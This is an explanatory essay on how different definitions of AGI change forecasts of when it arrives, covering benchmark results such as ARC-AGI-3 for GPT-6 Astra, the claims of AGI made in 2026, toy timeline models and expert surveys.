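Levels of AGI, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle, instead of giving a single percentage. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), and "superhuman". A chess program, for example, can be superhuman but narrow. The paper classed the chatbots of 2023 as general but put them at the lowest performance level, as "emerging AGI".

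Burnell and colleagues describe how to measure the range of abilities. Their ten faculties overlap with those of Hendrycks and colleagues but also include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They recommend measuring speed separately from the ten, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

In the proposed evaluation, a system would attempt a wide range of private tasks for each of ten faculties, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should be representative of adults with at least a high-school degree or its equivalent. For each faculty, the evaluators would calculate the share of people the system outperforms, then plot the ten results as a profile.

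Measuring a system by the percentage of people it beats makes different tasks easier to compare. A raw score of 60% might be excellent on one test and dismal on another, but beating 60% of people means the same on both. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems. The first is below the human median in at least one of ten faculties and would probably struggle with some real situations. The second is above the median in all ten, and the third is at the 99th percentile in all ten.

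Well below half of people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be only one in 1,024 (one half multiplied by itself ten times). The real share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A system that barely passed this test would therefore have a better all-round profile than most of the people in the sample, even though no single result would be remarkable.

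The main drawback is that the measurements did not exist when the framework came out in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, particularly for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and were working with academics to build new ones.

They also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system can accomplish, not how, and would test a complete product with its built-in tools. A model that writes notes to a file at night and reads them in the morning could do well on their memory tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues might see a contortion that hides its lack of lasting memory. Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach has an odd consequence, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the complete product is more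 useful for a planner who cares about what AI systems will do in the world, but a model's "intelligence" can then change as soon as someone writes better software around it.

### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, has long argued that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills. Enough training can produce a high score on almost any familiar task, so the score may reflect the training more than the system's ability to handle something new. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, this ability falls mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth ten points out of a hundred.

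ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and carry out a plan. People can solve all of the games. To measure learning, the test compares the number of actions an AI takes to complete each level with a human baseline. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the score for each level is calculated by dividing the baseline by the AI's number of actions and squaring the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

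The score is therefore not the percentage of games a system solved. A system that completed every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline on each would score about 63%. A system that played some games perfectly and got stuck in others might get the same score.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores came from the same model, run with different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other harness uses features of OpenAI's service that preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

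Preserving the earlier reasoning affected Astra's score more than raising its reasoning effort did. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so 62.7% is the right figure for measuring Astra's improvement over Sol, though many news reports used 99.9%. The 99.9% score is more relevant to what Astra can do for a paying customer. In an earlier dispute over Sol's score, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use.

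The two scores also complicate the argument about memory. Astra did much better once it could keep its own train of thought, which fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that memory is a bottleneck. But engineers relieved this bottleneck with software around the model, the kind of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues distrust. They also relieved it only in part, because Astra needed to remember only as far back as the start of a game, which is a different problem from remembering a colleague's preferences for six months.

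By November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for a version of Google's Gemini 4 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so doing well on abstract puzzles does not guarantee success in an unfamiliar game.

ARC Prize doesn't conclude that the leading models are AGI. It says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it makes a harder test when models catch up. This approach is consistent with its definition, because a few dozen or even a few hundred games can't represent "any skill". It also means that no score on an existing test would be enough to show that AGI had arrived. But progress had been twice as fast as Chollet predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks,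 mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

### The claims of September 2026

Astra's launch also brought the most prominent claims so far that AGI exists. OpenAI called the launch the beginning of "the AGI era", and its president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived."

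Four days later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which is associated with an academic conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

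Some of the older tests were never run on Astra. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Other proposed tests require a body. In the coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Astra is software and could not attempt this by itself, but many people would not consider that a mental limitation.

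The available results for Astra were uneven. It was nearly perfect on FrontierMath's hardest problems, but OpenAI reported only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores can't be turned into a Google DeepMind profile without results from a representative sample of people on the same tasks.

The society also asked which system a claim refers to, since abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That model was more capable than Astra, which OpenAI used to formalise and verify the proposed proof. Someone who thinks of AGI as a single mind should count only what Astra did, but a government worried about what a company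 can do with all its models together has less reason to separate them.

One of the tests in the comparison comes from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They chose ten very different tasks, ranging from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of the "G" in AGI. Unlike an average or a lowest score, this rule counts only how many tasks a system passes, so a system can meet the threshold after failing two tasks completely but not after narrowly failing three.

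Marcus cited these tasks in his reply to Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he had called the model impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI did not prove AGI. He expected the model to do best where answers can be checked and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, took the opposite side. Forrester complained that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had switched to them after helping to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The first complaint is fair for the hardest tasks, since very few well-educated adults make Nobel-worthy discoveries, but a system could fail two such tasks and still complete the other eight.

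In August 2025, before anyone knew how Astra would perform, Forrester published a definition of AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building tools. It later judged Astra against this definition and found that it built tools well, learned within a single session but kept nothing afterwards, and was weak at collaboration. Forrester called this the first of four stages, "competent AGI". But it describes a system at this stage as effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system that does no more than this seems to lack both the generality and the autonomy in Forrester's definition.

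Brockman and Huang may have been right under some definition, but they would have to choose one before anyone could check. Astra would need full marks for every ability, including lasting memory, under the most demanding reading of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and no published score shows that it has them. Under the oldest and loosest definitions, AGI had arrived years before Astra.

### Already here, or still missing something

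Some serious researchers think AGI arrived before Astra, as the February 2026 article in *Nature* argued. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI was already here.

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas begins his argument to Musser by distinguishing how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything, including tasks nobody had directly trained them for. These models learn by predicting the next word, which requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities.

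Some patients with brain damage can't speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so human language and reasoning are at least partly separate. This makes it harder to compare language models with people. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two abilities aren't so cleanly divided in language models. He adds that the models can use other software for tasks they do badly, which again raises the question of whether abilities that depend on other software count toward AGI.

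Agüera y Arcas and "Levels of AGI" mostly agree about the facts. Both would describe a chatbot from 2023 as general but not very capable. Agüera y Arcas thinks this is enough to call it AGI, while most people who plan around AGI are waiting for something more capable. His definition is a reasonable reading of the word "general", but it is of little use to a planner, because a date that has already passed can't help anyone decide when to finish a project.

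Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks that current systems learn and reason wastefully. He believes a truly intelligent machine would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read less. It would not need to read the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer a simple question.

Bach's standard resembles Chollet's, but he counts different resources. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a game, but not the text it read during training or the electricity it uses between moves. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it learned efficiently by one measure, but its training still required far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A scientist trying to understand intelligence may care a great deal about this wasteful learning, but an employer deciding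 whether to replace a worker will care only if it makes the system expensive or unable to learn on the job.

Goertzel, whose book made the term AGI familiar to researchers, has a different criticism. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is an odd argument against human-level intelligence, because a machine that can do only what an accomplished AI researcher can do may still be better than most people at most mental tasks. The second is a real disagreement about which abilities belong on the list. Burnell and colleagues considered including creativity as a separate faculty but left it out because judgements about whether a new idea is any good are so subjective. They instead measure some of the ingredients of creativity, such as the ability to produce many different ideas.

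### Top experts and Einstein

Two further definitions set the human standard much higher than a well-educated adult. Kokotajlo's TED-AI milestone requires a system to match top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A system could get a perfect score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still fall well short, because even an outstanding all-rounder is not a top expert in law, chemistry and translation at once. "Virtually all" allows some failures but doesn't specify how many or whether they can be important ones, and there is no standard test for TED-AI.

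Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In his proposed "Einstein test", developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. By contrast, researchers at his company propose a human sample of ordinary adults who finished secondary school for their cognitive profiles.

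The test is meant to measure the creativity that Goertzel finds missing. Proving a famous conjecture is extremely difficult, but someone has already stated the problem. Einstein had to decide that gravity needed a new theory and work out what kind of theory it should be.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train their best models, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. The developers would also know the answer and could accidentally reveal it through their choice of training problems. Even a clear pass would be evidence of ability only in theoretical physics. A system might derive general relativity and still be unable to remember yesterday's grocery list, which is why Hassabis's definition also requires the full range of abilities.

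Despite this demanding standard, Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, or around 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer estimates from February, so it is unclear how quickly he changed his mind.

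Hassabis's forecast shows that someone can use a strict definition of AGI without expecting a late date. A forecaster's date depends on how hard the milestone is and how fast they expect AI to improve, and Hassabis evidently expects very fast improvement. Someone who expects slow progress could choose a much easier milestone and still give a later year. But to be consistent, Hassabis must expect any milestone that every AGI under his definition would meet to arrive no later than AGI itself.

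## Why a stricter definition gives a later date, and by how much

Hassabis has to order his forecasts that way because a stricter definition can't be met before a looser one. Definition B is stricter than definition A if every system that meets B also meets A. The first system to meet B therefore also meets A, so A must be met by then.

HLMI, for example, covers every task, so machines that reached it would also do most economically valuable work better than people, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. HLMI therefore can't arrive before the charter's AGI, however fast AI advances.

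### What the rule requires of a forecaster

Every possible future in which HLMI exists by 2035 is also a future in which the charter's AGI exists by 2035. There may be other futures that contain the charter's AGI without HLMI. A consistent forecaster therefore gives the stricter milestone no higher a probability than the looser one, whichever year they consider. If *T* stands for the date of arrival, then for every year *t*:

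P(*T*_B ≤ *t*) ≤ P(*T*_A ≤ *t*)

The 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile for B therefore each fall in the same year as A's or later.

The rule doesn't apply to the mode, which is the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2029 and 40% in 2030, and gives B 35% in 2029, 33% in 2030 and 32% in 2031. These forecasts obey the rule, but the most likely year is 2030 for A and 2029 for B. Someone who compared only the most likely years would think that B, the stricter milestone, comes first.

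The rule also applies only to forecasts that one person makes at one time and on one set of assumptions. If one person's date for a stricter definition is earlier than another person's date for a looser one, the two simply disagree about AI.

Nothing in the rule says how large the gap should be. A week would satisfy it, and so would a century. To estimate the gap, a forecaster has to say how likely the extra requirement is to be satisfied once the looser definition is:

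P(B by *t*) = P(A by *t*) × P(B by *t*, given A by *t*)

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 has a median of 2030 for TED-AI. Suppose a planner accepts that forecast but also requires TED-AI to pass a further test. The planner thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the first such systems will pass it, and a one-in-three chance that passing it will take many decades more. The stricter milestone then reaches 50% when TED-AI reaches 75%, since two-thirds of 75 is 50. In the breakdown by presidential term that Forethought published, Kokotajlo's curve reaches 76% in January 2037, so the extra test delays the median by more than six years.

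The stricter definition moves the early end of the forecast much less. The stricter milestone reaches a 10% chance when TED-AI reaches 15%, which happens on the same curve in 2027 or 2028, within about a year of TED-AI's own 10% point. An extra requirement delays the date most where the curve is flattest. The definition therefore matters less to a planner who worries mainly about very early arrival than to one who wants to be nearly sure that AGI has come.

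### "Most" against "all"

Definitions also differ in how much of human work they require, and a small model shows how far this can move the date. Suppose that all work consists of ten kinds of task, and that AI masters each kind at a random time, independently of the others. The times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten years, starting in December 2026, so each year AI has about a 9.5% chance of mastering any remaining kind of task, no matter how long it has already taken.

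With ten tasks outstanding, the first falls after one year on average (ten years divided by ten). Nine tasks are then left, so the next takes ten-ninths of a year, the one after that ten-eighths, and so on. For *n* tasks with a mean of *M* years each, the expected wait until AI has mastered *k* of them is:

*M* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

| Tasks required | Expected wait | Expected date | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2050 |
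|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of ten | 6.5 years | 2033 | 21% | Over 99% |
| Six of ten | 8.5 years | 2035 | 7% | Over 99% |
| Nine of ten | 19.3 years | 2046 | Under 0.1% | 77% |
| All ten | 29.3 years | 2056 | Under 0.1% | 39% |

One belief about technology thus produces both planning horizons. A person who means half of all work by "AGI" will say 2033 and start preparing now, and a person who means all of it will say 2056. They could share every opinion about AI and still argue for an evening. (The medians come a little earlier than the expected dates, after about 6 years for five tasks, 18 for nine and 27 for all ten, because a few very long waits pull the averages up.)

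Most of the delay comes at the end. On average, the tenth task takes ten years after the ninth, which is longer than the first six take together.

The result for "all" also depends on how finely the work is divided. With a hundred kinds of task instead of ten, and the same mean, reaching half of them takes 6.9 years and reaching ninety takes 22.6, both close to the earlier figures. Reaching all hundred takes 51.9 years, which puts the date in 2078. A forecaster who takes "every task" to mean a long list may therefore give a much later year than one who thinks of a few broad categories.

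Real tasks are not equally hard, and nobody knows whether ten years is the right mean, but the last few tasks are important either way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that when AI automates the economy will probably depend on progress in the last skills it masters. It also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks it studied mostly left out the key skills of both. Forecasters have good data on the tasks that AI masters early but poor data on the last ones, which determine the date under a strict definition.

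### When the tasks share a cause

The weakest assumption in the model is that the ten dates are independent. AI companies often use the same methods, chips and researchers for many tasks, so a breakthrough on one task can bring forward the dates for others. The most important possible common cause is an AI that automates AI research, since it could speed up work on all the remaining tasks.

Suppose such a system appears in December 2031, and AI then masters the remaining tasks ten times as fast. The part of each wait before that date stays the same, and the rest shrinks to a tenth. In the wait for all ten tasks, the first five years are almost always unaffected, and the other 24.3 years become 2.4, for a total of 7.4 years. The table also shows a weaker version, in which the research AI only doubles the pace.

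| Tasks required | No common cause | Pace doubles in December 2031 | Pace rises tenfold in December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of ten | 6.5 years (2033) | 5.5 years (2032) | 4.7 years (2031) |
| Nine of ten | 19.3 years (2046) | 12.1 years (2039) | 6.4 years (2033) |
| All ten | 29.3 years (2056) | 17.1 years (2044) | 7.4 years (2034) |

The gap between the dates for half of the tasks and for all of them falls from almost 23 years to under 12 if the pace doubles, and to less than three if it rises tenfold. So how much a person needs to care about the definition depends largely on how much they expect AI to speed up AI research.

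Lifland and colleagues expect narrow and broad milestones to have a strong common cause. In November 2026 they all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that the same year would end with TED-AI, which covers virtually all mental work rather than one profession. Those at the upper end of that range therefore gave both milestones better than even odds of arriving before 2028.

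Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of how AI could speed up AI research, is more cautious about the size of the effect. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he breaks the feedback into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks recent evidence suggests the supply of labour is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about whether labour alone is enough, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Progress has already roughly doubled in speed without reaching that limit, which he thinks rules out the most pessimistic positions, but the limit could still slow progress later. His argument gives good grounds for expecting at least the middle column of the table, and the right-hand column remains possible.

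A common cause narrows the gap between definitions but doesn't make either date more certain. If the research AI appeared in 2046 instead of 2031, five tasks would again take about 6.5 years, and all ten would take about 20, even with a tenfold speed-up. A forecaster who can't say whether 2031 or 2046 is more realistic will have a wide range of possible dates under any strict definition.

### Fast and slow progress

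Some definitions ask for a higher level of the same ability, such as longer tasks, instead of a wider range of abilities. The delay is then easy to calculate if the ability grows exponentially. The usual measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. If one definition requires tasks *r* times as long as another does, the delay is:

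doubling time × log₂ *r*

A definition that requires a time horizon eight times as long is met three doublings later. In the original data discussed by METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so three doublings would take about 21 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which shortens the delay to about 11 months. Faster progress brings both dates forward and closer together, so the choice of definition matters less to people who expect AI to keep accelerating.

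The same calculation applies to reliability. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. That is a factor of about ten, or 3.4 doublings. A definition that requires 80% therefore gives a date about a year later at the faster pace and about two years later at the slower one.

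Many employers would want far better than 80%. METR hasn't measured the horizon at 99%, which would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and any faulty tasks could skew the result. METR fits a logistic curve to success rate against task length, and if Astra's two figures lie on such a curve, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, eleven doublings below its 50% horizon of 12 hours. Even at 3.6 months per doubling, a definition that required 99% would be met more than three years after one that required 50%. This is a long extrapolation, so the figure is only a rough guide.

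*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised both the requirement and the estimated pace of progress. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, would need a horizon of three years at 80% reliability. He lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so the lower requirement accounts for roughly six to nine months of that shift, depending on the doubling time used. The figure is approximate because his model allows growth to be faster than exponential.

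By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become less confident in the method. It wrote that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. If an engineer's job includes something that longer tasks of the same kind never test, a forecaster can't predict when AI will be able to do that job by counting doublings of the time horizon.

Abilities also improve at different speeds. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found that horizons doubled about every three months in mathematics contests but only about every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving software. At those rates, three doublings would take about nine months in mathematics contests and five years in self-driving. Tasks that require AI to use a computer by looking at the screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than software and reasoning tasks. Their horizons were growing at a similar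 rate, which put them about two years behind. These figures are old, and the self-driving estimate used a different method from the rest, but they still show how adding one slowly improving skill to a definition can make its date much later.

Some requirements don't speed up when AI does. Suppose the software for a strict definition is eight doublings away, and the definition also requires a licence that takes regulators four years to grant once the software is ready. The software takes 56 months at seven months per doubling, or 29 months at 3.6. The licence adds 48 months either way, which is a little under half of the total wait at the slower pace and more than three-fifths at the faster one. Here, faster progress makes the choice of definition matter more in proportion, because that choice determines whether the licence counts. The time factories need to build robots, or the years buyers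 take to change how they work, would have a similar effect. A capable enough AI might shorten these delays too, by designing better factories or preparing the licence application, but a forecaster has to argue for that separately.

### Definitions with no fixed order

The rule that a stricter definition gives a later date doesn't apply when two definitions each admit some systems that the other excludes. This is often true of economic and cognitive definitions.

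An AI service might draft contracts, keep accounts, write software and deal with customers better than human staff, in jobs that make up 60% of the value of all paid work. It might look up past cases in a company's database, while the model itself retains nothing from one day to the next. This service would be AGI under OpenAI's charter. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such workarounds, so under their definition it could get zero for storing new memories and then could not score above 90%. In that case, AI would meet OpenAI's economic definition before it met theirs.

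A laboratory system could get full marks for all ten abilities in the cognitive definition of AGI, including lasting memory, before it outperformed people at most valuable work. It would be like a very well-educated adult who has never held a job. It would know some law and some medicine, but employers mostly pay lawyers and doctors for what they learned in years of training and practice, and it would have no body with which to lay bricks. It could learn many occupations, as a bright graduate could, but until it did, it would meet only the cognitive definition. A forecaster can consistently expect either definition to be met first.

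A single condition can change which of two definitions is met first. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition seems much less strict than HLMI, but it requires a commercial product, so a developer that built HLMI and never sold it would meet only the HLMI definition.

AI may also cause considerable social change before it reaches human level, although the three stages described by Sarma and colleagues put human level first for any one capability. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) argues that firms may rebuild their procedures around AI, cut the staff who could do the work without it, and lose the old skills. They would then depend on AI before anyone agreed that AGI existed. On this account, a labour ministry that waited for AGI before acting would act too late.

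Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that a system could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons while falling short of every definition of AGI, so the danger could begin before the date a security agency expects AGI. They also mention definitions based on inputs, such as the amount of computation used in training. Officials may find these easier to check, but the amount of computation doesn't determine what a system can do, and a model below a compute threshold might be better than one above it.

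A planner who doesn't know which of two milestones will come first can still put limits on the chance of reaching one or both by a given date. If someone gives economic AGI a 40% chance by 2035 and cognitive AGI a 30% chance by the same year, the chance of at least one by then is between 40% and 70%, depending on how likely it is that both happen. The chance of a single system that meets both definitions by then is at most 30%. It could be lower than the chance of reaching both milestones, because a different system might reach each one.

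### Complaints about moving definitions

Since the definition affects the date, people suspect one another of choosing definitions to get the date they want. Sceptics are often accused of tightening the definition whenever a machine meets the old one. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after every advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, to keep the two apart. Agüera y Arcas told him that many people who say "AGI" today mean what he would call superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues mention that, in a small set of historical predictions, forecasters tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. Steady tightening would help explain this pattern, though ordinary misjudgement could also produce it.

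Some of this tightening is reasonable. People proposed chess as a test because they thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. Chess programs then played superbly but could do nothing else, so dropping the test corrected a false belief about chess without changing the idea of AGI. Similarly, the ARC Prize Foundation replaces tests that models have mastered but keeps its definition of AGI. Criticism of the tightening is fairer when someone replaces the definition itself or adds requirements that most educated adults would fail.

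The opposite accusation is that companies loosen the definition so they can announce success. The critics Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions vary in ways that mainly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. There is plenty of circumstantial evidence for a commercial motive. According to Huxiu, for example, when Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived, he also mentioned the Nvidia hardware that had trained Astra and another 400,000 chips about to come online.

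The accusation fits OpenAI less well. Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel's confirmation of AGI would also have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, yet OpenAI made no declaration while those terms were in force. Greg Brockman made his claim in September 2026, about four months after the companies had removed the clause. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether this was an official announcement, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept tied to the company's mission. There are at least two possible reasons OpenAI didn't make the claim in 2025: it may have expected the panel to reject a loose claim, or it may not have had a model it considered good enough. Publicity is still a motive, but OpenAI would have that motive whether the claim was true or false.

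The same article argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because nobody would still be arguing if a model had really crossed the threshold. But the ordering rule implies that people with different definitions will all agree only once a system meets the strictest one. Continued disagreement is therefore evidence only that no system has met that definition, and AI may have met easier ones years ago.

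Outsiders can check whether a definition has changed if the original is on record, as it was when the AGI Society compared Astra with older tests. Forecasters can make this easier by reporting changes as Kokotajlo did with the Automated Coder. He kept the milestone, published the old and new task lengths he thought it required, and gave his reason. A forecaster who changes the milestone itself can give dates under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can tell how much of the shift comes from the definition and how much from new evidence about AI. In the ten-task model, raising the requirement from five tasks to nine moves the forecast from 2033 to 2046, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

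## What surveys and forecasting panels show when the definition changes

The ten-task model is invented, so it can't show how far real forecasters move their dates when the definition changes. Measuring that requires asking groups with the same mix of opinions differently worded questions. The October 2023 survey of AI researchers comes closest, because it randomly assigned each person a wording.

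### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 forecast HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 forecast FAOL, which covers every occupation. Each person gave three estimates, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. They had run very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

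| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The HLMI date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in the single year when ChatGPT came out. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from only two of the six venues, but the change in the sample doesn't explain the jump, because researchers from the other four held similar opinions.

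The gap between the milestones is much smaller at the 10% probability level. The average forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years.

The effect of the wording is visible in the raw answers, without any curve-fitting. In AI Impacts' published tables, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. The respondents came from the same population and answered in the same three weeks of October, so different beliefs about AI can't account for the fifteenfold gap.

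The need to coordinate the tasks within an occupation doesn't justify the gap in respondents' forecasts, because coordination is also a task and HLMI covers every task. A shopkeeper, for example, has to make ordering, pricing and bookkeeping work together from month to month. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers advice organisation, suggests two other explanations. Respondents may have pictured a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that machines could do but nobody wants them to, although the survey instructed respondents to ignore advantages of that kind. They may also not have thought about the questions very carefully.

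Other answers in the survey support this second explanation. 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2043, while the median chance of HLMI over the same 20 years was 30%. Machines that do every task better than people can do AI research, so no consistent forecaster could give HLMI the higher probability. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but as a group the researchers expected AI to take longer to do this one job than to do every task.

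Respondents also gave a median 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. This requires more ability than FAOL, although the question left out cost. The estimate is hard to reconcile with a median FAOL date 69 years after the median HLMI date, even though the gap between two medians isn't the same as the median gap.

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance AI had come in their own area since they began working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years that the direct questions gave for HLMI than to the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

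The likeliest explanation is the order of the questions. Before dating FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. People who dated HLMI were not asked these questions first and may have imagined a few broad kinds of work. The ten-task model showed how much this can matter, since the date for "all" depends on how long a list the forecaster has in mind. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking for the hardest task before the HLMI question.

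Researchers' forecasts for broad milestones also seem only loosely tied to their forecasts for specific tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by 13 years, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 48. These larger shifts look more like a change of mood, though researchers could defend them if the year's news had changed their minds mainly about the most difficult work.

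### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues varied the form of the question as well as the milestone. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability of a milestone, such as a 50% chance of HLMI, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

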